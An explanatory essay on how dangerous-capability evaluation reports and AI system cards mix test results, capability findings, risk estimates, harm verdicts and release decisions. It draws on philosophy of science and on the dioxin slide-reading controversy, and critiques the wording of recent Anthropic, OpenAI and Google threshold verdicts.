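# Separating capability findings from harm verdicts in dangerous capability evaluation reports

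## What these reports contain and who relies on them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Developers mostly test for help with biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, for skill at cyberattacks, and for the ability to do AI research without people. When developers release a new model, they usually publish the results in a system card, a public report that some companies call a model card or a model report. System cards also cover many other subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has chapters on health answers, hallucinations and how well the model keeps to restrictions, and the part on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71.

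The tests come in four main kinds. A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of questions with a marking scheme. In an agent task, the model uses tools such as a command line to work towards a goal, such as breaking into software that the testers have set up. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as web search, and the uplift is how much better the first group does. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, notes in its overview *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture, while red-teaming and uplift studies take longer and give better evidence about risk outside the test.

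Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A low score can result from a lack of ability or from trained refusals to answer questions the model could have answered. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, together with the best tools available. They still treat the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may find better methods later. To interpret a score, testers often compare it with a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test.

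### Thresholds and safeguards

A frontier AI safety policy sets out what a developer will do if its tests find certain abilities in a model. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The policies share the concept of a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, content filters and access controls.

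OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat would reach Critical, and OpenAI would need safeguards during development too. These rules date from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

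Before a release, the policy requires staff to run automated tests and compare the scores with preset levels that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper tests. The committee considers the scores but is not bound by them, since the policy also leaves room for "holistic judgment". If the model has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

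The committee often has to ask whether it can rule out a capability, that is, show by evidence that the model lacks it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Both statements can lead to the same precautions, but the August one is about the state of the evidence rather than the model itself. Ruling out capabilities has become harder elsewhere too. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that confident judgments of this sort now rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

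### Who reads them

Release committees are the first readers, and they work from the internal reports rather than the public card. OpenAI's committee has to advise on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). To do that, it needs the test results, a description of the safeguards and some assessment of the remaining risk.

Governments read the public version to decide whether to step in and what to prepare for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, argues that thorough documentation helps governments and other outsiders avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and gives them time to build defences. Legal duties now add to the demand for these reports. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier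 AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Outside testers want the methods because they may try to repeat a test or judge whether it supports the conclusion. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and the Astra system card includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private testing organisation. McCaslin and colleagues complain that many system cards lack the detail this work requires about how the testers ran an evaluation, what the results were, and how those results led to the judgment about danger.

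Journalists pass on a much shorter version. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports in a single sentence that Astra is OpenAI's first model over the "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that access will start with businesses. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds a brief explanation of what the threshold means. OpenAI had already done much of the shortening in its *Safety overview* (2026), the summary that came with the card. The overview's first point is that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and it contains no score from a cyberattack test.

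Customers have more practical concerns. A company that plans to build on Astra needs to know about OpenAI's warning that the model's safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious link to hacking. The company's security team may care more about what attackers could do with a model that capable.

### Five kinds of statement

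Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical model, Model A, on 200 written questions, each of which describes a failed laboratory experiment and asks for the likely cause. Model A gets 122 right, or 61%, while experts average 22%. The developer labels the model "High" and releases it with filters. A full account of how the developer got from the score to the release would contain five kinds of statement.

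| Kind of statement | What it is | For Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | What testers observed in an evaluation, such as a score with its conditions and uncertainty | "122 of 200 correct" |
| Capability finding | A descriptive claim, inferred from test results, about what the model can do and under what conditions | "Troubleshoots written laboratory problems better than the average expert" |
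| Risk estimate | A claim about how likely or how large the resulting harm is, given actors, obstacles and safeguards | "Adds so much risk a year" |
| Harm verdict | A judgment that a capability or risk is, or is not, dangerous enough to matter | "High" |
| Decision | What the developer does in response | "Release with filters" |

None of these follows from the one above it without some further premise.

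**From result to finding.** If the 200 questions are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% interval around Model A's score runs from about 54% to 68%, well above 22%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the finding is about laboratory problems in general, so the developer has to assume that the questions resemble the problems experts meet, that the experts had a fair chance, with enough time and questions from their own field, and that the model had not seen the answers in training (contamination). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI was concerned enough about contamination to build a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

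The choice of baseline matters just as much. In sample text for developers, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model's score of 61% would be only minor evidence of expert-level skill, and the developer would have to test further. Model A also scored 61%, but this supports a much stronger finding because it was compared with experts, who averaged 22%.

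**From finding to risk.** According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens something that currently stops a particular actor from doing harm. The explainer uses the image of a ladder leading up to a gate. Each actor already has some rungs (money, materials, training, a laboratory), the model may add a few more, and the risk depends on the rungs still missing. A state weapons programme already employs people who can work out why an experiment failed, so Model A may add little there. A novice with no laboratory cannot run the experiments the model advises on. The skill probably matters most to someone in between, but the developer cannot learn from the 200 questions how many such people there are or how many of them would try.

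A developer fills this gap with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. The threat model in the specimen text of McCaslin and colleagues is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Troubleshooting is relevant because of their stated assumption that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such groups. If that assumption is wrong, Model A could get all 200 questions right and the risk would hardly change. Good performance on written questions may also fail to carry over to laboratory work, a gap that uplift trials have begun to measure. A risk estimate also has to specify the safeguards, because Model A poses less risk with working filters than without them.

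**From risk to verdict.** Suppose the developer does estimate the risk, and concludes that Model A adds one chance in 100,000 a year of an attack that kills thousands. Two readers could accept that figure and still disagree about whether "High" is the right verdict. One might think the added risk is small compared with the natural risk of a pandemic, while the other might think no company should add to the chance of mass death. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a better estimate would not settle that. Established risk management separates estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage of risk analysis, in which the organisation works out likelihood and consequences, and a later stage of risk evaluation, in which it compares them with criteria it set at the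 start.

AI developers often name in advance the capabilities that they would regard as intolerably risky without safeguards, so that a finding about a new model leads directly to a rating such as "High". A good argument for this is that developers don't have to estimate again, for every release, how many people want to make a pathogen. But that estimate is then part of the threshold, so a reader who wants to check it must look there, and it may not be stated as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI for not using explicit probabilities when it decides whether a capability poses a "real risk" of severe harm. Anthropic has moved some way towards explicit estimates, and since February 2026 its policy has provided for Risk Reports that quantify risk across its deployed models.

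**From verdict to decision.** The decision about what to do with Model A depends on more than its "High" verdict. Releasing it with filters makes sense only if the filters hold up against determined users, and neither the score nor the verdict shows whether they do. The decision can also depend on what other companies do. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protections, provided, among other conditions, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and that OpenAI announces the change. With Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened its protections, then began a limited release two days after it announced the Critical verdict. Its announcement included test scores, a capability finding, the verdict and the release plan. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, but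 gave no figure for how likely or how large the harm might be.

A reader who doubts the "High" rating for Model A may question the test questions, the threat model or the standard of acceptable risk, and each doubt calls for different evidence. If the system card goes directly from "122 of 200" to "High", the reader can't tell which doubt to pursue. UK AISI, the government institute that tested Astra, has published the principle that evaluators should explicitly state their justifications and uncertainties when they draw conclusions about real-world impact. Many system cards fall short of that. Does it matter for later decisions when a report skips or merges these steps, and how can its authors avoid this?

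## Whether measurement can be separated from judgment

Both questions assume that an author can keep the five kinds of statement apart. Philosophers of science have disagreed about this since the late 1940s, and American regulators faced the same problem when deciding which chemicals to restrict as possible causes of cancer.

By the early 1980s, federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had become bitterly controversial, and some critics feared that policy was distorting the science. Congress ordered a study of whether one body should analyse the risks while another made the rules. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the policy options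 and picks one, which brings in engineering, economics and politics. The report urged agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two. For Model A, the test result, the capability finding and the risk estimate would all be part of assessment, while the harm verdict and the decision would be part of management.

The committee recommended much less than full separation. It advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and managers need to talk to each other and no administrative structure had clearly worked better than the rest. It also thought that assessment involved policy. Researchers had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, while animal tests had implicated some 1,500, so assessors usually had to infer the effect of small doses on people from the effect of large doses on rats. There was often more than one reasonable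 way to do this. The National Research Council called the choice among them "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to make it in advance, in written guidelines.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Thirty years earlier, Rudner had argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science cannot avoid choices of this kind. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that anyone would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

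The argument applies to evaluation reports. When a developer rules out a capability, it accepts the hypothesis that the model lacks that capability, and somebody has to decide how certain the developer must be to do so.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus, which a physician may give to a child and a veterinarian to a monkey. The physician needs to be surer that the batch is safe, so a scientist who declares it good or bad cannot serve both. Applying the physician's standard to both would be too strict for the monkey. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is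 free of active virus, each can decide whether it is high enough for their purpose.

System cards have an even more varied readership. A release committee deciding on filters, a government deciding whether to expand its vaccine stocks and a company deciding whether to buy access stand to lose different things if they misjudge Model A. The label "High" suits the committee's decision but may be a poor guide for the other two.

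### One probability, two verdicts

Jeffrey assumed a standard rule of rational choice, which is to take the action with the best expected outcome. Let p be the probability that Model A gives novices the kind of help that worries the developer. Let c be the harm from needless precaution, such as a delayed release or filters that block honest biologists. Let L be the extra harm from missing a real danger, compared with having had the precautions in place.

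| | Danger is real (probability p) | Danger is not real (probability 1 − p) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | 0 | c | (1 − p)c |
| Take none | L | 0 | pL |

Precaution is worth it when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to p > c/(c + L).

Two readers of the report can share the finding and the probability and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose they agree that p is 5%. One thinks a missed danger would be 10 times as bad as a needless precaution, so her cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1%, and she would release the model without extra safeguards. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, so his cut-off is 1/101, or 1.0%, and he wants the safeguards. Precautions have an expected loss of 0.95c for both of them, but going without has an expected loss of 0.5c for her and 5c for him.

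Some of the gap between 10 and 100 may be factual. The readers may disagree about how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die, and evidence about that belongs in a risk estimate. The rest is a disagreement about how heavily deaths should weigh against delay. The gap affects the verdict only at intermediate values of p, since both readers would want precautions at 20% and neither would at 0.5%. A reviewer who dislikes the developer's values can therefore first check whether the reviewer's own values would have changed the verdict.

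The formula also quantifies Rudner's point. To rule out the danger, the first reader must be at least 90.9% sure that it is absent, and the second at least 99.0% sure. OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra therefore depended on how much certainty the company wanted as well as on the test results. An outsider who knows only the results cannot tell whether OpenAI had serious suspicions or a very demanding standard.

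Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious difficulties with his view and acknowledged that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that real science looks quite different from his account, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving a degree of confirmation.

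The regress is less damaging to an evaluation report than it sounds, because an error in p matters only when it moves p across a reader's cut-off. If the true figure for Model A is 6% rather than 5%, neither reader changes their mind. If a developer reports a range, such as 2% to 8%, readers can see whether their cut-off falls inside it. The more practical worry is that no one may be able to estimate p that well for a new model.

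The format of a report can also force a value judgment. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for science advisers partly by examining how they must communicate their results. If a reporting template offers only "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, a tester whose confidence lies on the border between two levels has to choose one, and will probably think about which mistake would be worse.

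The philosopher Gregor Betz answered arguments of this sort in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), which defends the ideal that moral and political values should play no part in deciding which scientific claims are justified. Betz pointed out that scientists can hedge a claim, by widening a range or adding conditions, until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They can then assert it without weighing the consequences of error, since error is no longer a practical concern.

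Hedging works well for part of the Model A report. The 95% interval around Model A's score ran from 54% to 68%. A far more cautious tester could insist on a 99.9% interval, which would run from about 50% to 72%, still far above the experts' average of 22%. The finding that Model A beats that average on questions of this type therefore holds under any plausible view of how bad an error would be. Hedging helps much less where evidence is thin. "Model A may or may not help novices" is certainly true, but a release committee can't use it, and testers who want to tell the committee more must again decide how much doubt to tolerate.

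### Judgments inside the measurement

Jeffrey and Betz both concentrate on what scientists report at the end. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists can go wrong before then, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results, and that the people who use the final figure never see those choices. In her view, scientists have to consider the foreseeable consequences of a mistake at each of these stages.

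Douglas's main example is a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed rats dioxin for two years and looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on it when they set limits for dioxin in the environment. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times. The table shows the counts she reports for the control group and for rats given 10 nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight a day.

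| Reading of the slides | Controls with tumours | Dosed rats with tumours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, original study | 9 of 86 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 points |
| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 16 of 86 (19%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 35 points |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 16 points |

The seven members of the 1990 team could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they settled it by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and regulators may then protect the public too little, while counting every doubtful growth as cancer will push them towards needless costs for industry. Hiding which slides came from which group would normally reduce the problem, but here the livers of the more heavily dosed rats showed other damage that an expert would recognise. After the 1990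 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

This partly undermines the idea of a separate measurement. In all three readings, the dosed rats had significantly more tumours than the controls, so the finding that this dose raises the tumour rate held up. But the size of the effect, which regulators needed, differed between readings.

The people who tested Model A made similar choices. They used written questions, which are quick to mark but may overstate the danger, and they compared the model with experts rather than undergraduates, which makes the same score look more impressive. If the answers are free text, a marker has to decide how to score a half-right diagnosis. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which makes the company less likely to miss a danger but more likely to report a skill that users of the released model could not easily reach.

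Error tolerance can change a finding even when nobody disputes the data. Suppose that Model A also attempts a hacking task 20 times and fails every time, and that the developer would worry about a success rate of 15% or more. If the attempts are independent, the testers can exclude any rate above 14% at 95% confidence, so they rule the capability out. At 99% confidence they can exclude only rates above 21%, so they cannot rule it out. Ten more failures would let them rule it out at either confidence level. Douglas points out that a larger or better test reduces both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Another ten attempts by a model will usually be much cheaper, so developers have less excuse for leaving a finding that depends on the choice of confidence level.

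Douglas limits the role of values to weighing the consequences of error. Wanting something to be true is still no reason to believe it, and if the chance of error is tiny, its consequences hardly matter. Betz holds a similar view on this last point, and together they suggest where a reviewer should focus. Model A's lead over the experts is too large for the testers' attitude to error to matter, but the claim "ruled out after 20 attempts" needs a close look.

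### Is "dangerous capability" a mixed claim?

Value judgments can also enter through the definitions of a claim's terms, and more evidence would not remove them. Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, discusses findings such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being". To test this, psychologists must first decide what counts as well-being, and they have at least three answers: a surplus of pleasant over unpleasant emotion, satisfaction with one's life, and good functioning. She calls an empirical hypothesis a mixed claim if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. Such a claim would remain value-laden even if values had no influence on how much evidence scientists demanded for it.

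"Dangerous capability" looks like a term of this kind. Two people who agree on every fact about Model A would also agree on whether it "answers these questions correctly more often than the average expert", but they could easily disagree on whether its capability is "dangerous", because they may differ over which harms count and how much risk is tolerable. One reader may see skill at finding software flaws as a threat, while another sees it as a defensive tool. Alexandrova defines mixed claims as causal or statistical, and "Model A has a dangerous capability" only attributes a property. But she extends the idea to measures and theories, and a sentence such as "extra training on biology papers increases dangerous capabilities" would fit her definition exactly.

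An author can often restate a mixed claim as a conditional. *Values in science* (Peters, 2020) defends this approach, which goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. For Model A, the conditional might read, "If a dangerous capability means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat, then Model A has one." Evidence can settle whether that is true, and a reader can accept it while thinking the definition is too broad or too narrow. A well-written capability threshold sets the definition in advance, so a reader can agree that Model A fits OpenAI's description of High without agreeing that such a model needs stronger safeguards.

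Alexandrova objects that the conditional only moves the value judgment elsewhere, since someone still has to choose the definition. She adds that scientists who have spent years on a subject often know which definitions are worth having, and that a strict division of labour would waste this knowledge. Peters replies that whoever chooses the definition can and should consult those scientists. His arrangement suits evaluation reports better. Biosecurity specialists know which laboratory skills attackers tend to get stuck on, so they ought to help write the thresholds, but they can do so openly and beforehand. Otherwise the report risks what Alexandrova calls inattention, in which scientists present a finding without mentioning the value assumptions behind it and readers take all of it for science. The sentence "Our tests found no dangerous capabilities" is an example if the report never defines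 "dangerous".

### What can be checked separately

The Research Council, which works for the US National Academies, later moved some way towards its critics. In 1983 its committee had treated risk characterization, the description of a risk's size and uncertainty, as the last step of assessment. In 1996 *Understanding Risk* described risk characterization as involving "complex, value-laden judgments" and called for dialogue between technical experts and the citizens affected. It also found that judgments enter much earlier, when analysts formulate the problem, choose which outcomes to consider and gather information. For an AI developer, the earliest such judgment is which harms to test for. A system card that covers only pathogens and cyberattacks gives readers no evidence about other harms.

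So neither half of an evaluation report is free of values, but people can still check parts of it separately, as they did with the dioxin slides. Each team of pathologists made debatable calls, but the slides had survived, so the next team could count again without agreeing on the right limit for dioxin. Similarly, someone who thinks "High" is an absurd rating for Model A can re-mark the 200 answers if the developer keeps them and shares them with reviewers. Someone who accepts the 122 can try different values for c and L and see whether the verdict changes.

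This depends on the authors disclosing the choices they made. Rudner wanted such disclosure because he thought scientists could be objective only if they were precise about the value judgments in their work. The 1983 committee likewise asked for written assessments that explain why the assessors preferred one inference to another, and rules for intelligence reports and medical guidelines make similar demands. For Model A, the developer would have to explain why it chose those 200 questions and those experts, how its markers treated doubtful answers, and how sure it wanted to be before reporting that it had ruled something out.

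## How recent system cards word their findings and verdicts

Current system cards disclose some of the choices behind their verdicts and omit others. This is easy to see in the chemical and biological summaries, where a developer has to turn many scores and expert opinions into a yes or no on a policy threshold. Anthropic has two such thresholds. CB-1 is roughly the ability to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare experts whose skill is the main barrier to inventing new ones.

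Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, has four sentences on the subject in its executive summary. The table below sorts all four, with one split because it makes two claims. It also includes lines from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* of July. The newest lines are from the cards for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Google line is older and comes from the company's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as quoted in Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025).

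| Card | Words | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" | Finding, verdict and decision mixed |
| | "it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1" | Capability finding, relative to another model |
| | "the weaknesses we considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model" | Capability finding plus an earlier harm verdict |
| | "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise" | Capability finding |
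| | "deploying Claude Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards" | Decision |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" | Capability finding and harm verdict in one label |
| | "achieved a score of 0.58" | Test result |
| | "low, but still not negligible" | Risk estimate, in words |
| Mowshowitz, on Mythos 5.2 | "no report to date has scored higher than 3 out of 10" | Test result |
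| | "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" | Capability finding |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" | Finding, verdict and decision mixed |
| | "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | Decision plus a harm verdict on the remaining risk |
| Turner, on GPT-6.2 Astra | "We do not yet have an indicative threshold" | Harm verdict withheld |
| | "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" | Capability finding |
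| Stein-Perlman, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" | Capability finding, used as a harm verdict |

The Opus 5.5 summary does not name the tests, give the model's scores, or estimate how much risk remains once the safeguards are on.

### What "treat as having CB-1 capabilities" means

The phrase could report a finding that Opus 5.5 can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon. It could describe a precaution, meaning that Anthropic is unsure whether the finding is true but acts as though it is. Or it could place the model in a category of the company's policy that requires a set of safeguards. A reviewer would need different evidence in each case. Better test scores could refute the finding, but the precaution might still be sensible even if the finding were much less likely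 to be true. The category only indicates which of Anthropic's rules apply.

"Treat as" seems mainly to express precaution. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. A developer could therefore use the phrase when it is nearly certain that Opus 5.5 can help novices or, if it uses the 1% cut-off from the earlier example, when it puts the chance at one in fifty.

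Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities "but not CB-2 capabilities", so the same verb covers two claims that need very different support. A developer can treat a model as more dangerous than it may be on thin evidence, because doing so is cautious, but treating it as less dangerous requires enough evidence to rule the capability out. Anthropic's reason for the CB-2 judgment is that Opus 5.5 shares weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5.1. It would be plainer to write that Anthropic has not established whether Opus 5.5 can significantly help novices, applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway, and concludes from those weaknesses that the model cannot replace scarce experts.

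OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.6 avoids this problem. The company says cautiously that it is "treating" the models as High in biology and chemistry, where it adds safeguards. It states directly that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement, where it does not add safeguards.

### How the statements run together

System cards often give a category where they should give a finding. OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4o card rated the model "Medium" for persuasion. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) found that the underlying results were mixed. By OpenAI's preregistered thresholds, the voice version rated low, and only the text version "marginally" crossed into medium. Samadi expects the category to be repeated more widely than the qualification, and press coverage of GPT-6 Astra suggests that a category's meaning can also change as it is repeated. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6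 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported in September 2026 that the model was OpenAI's first to hit the "critical" cybersecurity "threat level". In OpenAI's policy, Critical is a level of capability. The threat also depends on who has access to the model and on its safeguards, which the same article calls significant.

Developers themselves sometimes go from saying that a model is "treated as" having a capability to saying that it has it. On page 2 of the Mythos 5.1 card (1 September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities. But on page 15 it describes its practice of treating such models conservatively, and on page 23 it concludes from the test scores that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Page 2 does mention "some uncertainty", but in a sentence that follows both the CB-1 and the CB-2 judgments, so a reader cannot tell how much of the doubt applies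 to each. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* contains a milder case. The company is "treating" two new versions as High in biology and chemistry, and two lines later it keeps the earlier safeguards "based on that assessment". "Assessment" suggests that OpenAI measured the models and found them High, but "treating" does not imply this.

A third habit is to give scores and a verdict with no stated rule connecting them. Anthropic ran three automated tests of skills related to known biological weapons on Mythos 5.1, and for each it specified in the card what it would regard as notable:

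| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, on planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene-synthesis companies | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

The model exceeded the set level on both virology tests, on the second by a factor of more than two and a half, but fell well short on the third test. From these results and its other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold. Alongside these scores, it does not explain how many notable results would turn "may" into "does", or why beating the average expert on virology questions should mark the point at which a novice gets significant help. The levels are useful because they stop the developer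 from deciding after the event what counts as impressive, but they apply to test scores, while the threshold concerns people making weapons.

The same gap appears at CB-2, where a wrong "no" would be more serious. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below CB-2, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". If no number would have triggered it, the exercise served a purpose other than testing for CB-2, and the developer should explain that purpose.

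Finally, a system card can compare a new model with an earlier one instead of making a direct claim about the new model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does this at both thresholds. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as CB-1 because it is broadly more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had "conservatively treated" as CB-1. Anthropic places Opus 5 below CB-2 because it judges the model less capable overall than Mythos 5, which it also placed below CB-2.

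If Mythos 5 lacks a capability and Opus 5 is weaker in that respect, then Opus 5 lacks it too, so the CB-2 argument is valid provided its premise about Mythos 5 holds. But Anthropic had doubts about that premise. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published six weeks earlier, called the CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The CB-1 argument shows only that Opus 5 is stronger than a model about which Anthropic had never reached a finding, so it justifies no more than carrying the precaution forward.

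Comparing each model with its predecessor also becomes less informative as small gains accumulate. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier. Mythos 5.1 then showed "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. Enough modest gains could together cross any threshold. Anthropic partly guards against this by naming the weaknesses that it thinks keep Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, such as poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A reviewer can test directly whether the model's successor still has these weaknesses.

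Small differences between models may not hold when the test changes. Anthropic updated its version of the image-based virology test for the Mythos 5.1 card. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not regard these gaps as meaningful for CB-1, which seems right and implies that nobody should rank the two models by them.

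Readers who compare verdicts across cards also have to check that the label still means the same thing. "Not CB-2", for example, was a different claim in June than in April. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical commentary on the website LessWrong, points out that the Opus 4.8 card narrowed CB-2 from significantly helping threat actors to substituting for scarce expertise. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the card. Twelve days later, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the new CB-2, but added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the older description of the threshold.

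### Stein-Perlman's critique of the 2025 reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, had already made most of these complaints in an essay. He reviewed the reports on several 2025 models and concluded that companies usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

Stein-Perlman's first case was OpenAI's o3. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with known biological threats, which would have counted as High. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, OpenAI considered o3's performance close to saturation, meaning scores were almost too high to tell strong models apart. On the others, o3 matched or substantially beat the experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results pointed towards a dangerous capability and certainly did not rule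 one out. OpenAI did not explain how it had reached the opposite view or what score would have changed its mind.

Google DeepMind's verdict was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet get people through the key bottlenecks. Stein-Perlman found that Google reported results for six multiple-choice tests, mentioned open-ended red-teaming without giving results, and did not compare the model's performance with that of humans. A reader could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

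Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern". It gave thresholds for many individual tests but, according to Stein-Perlman, mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. It also repeatedly stressed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which proves little, because a model less capable than Opus 4 could still be dangerous.

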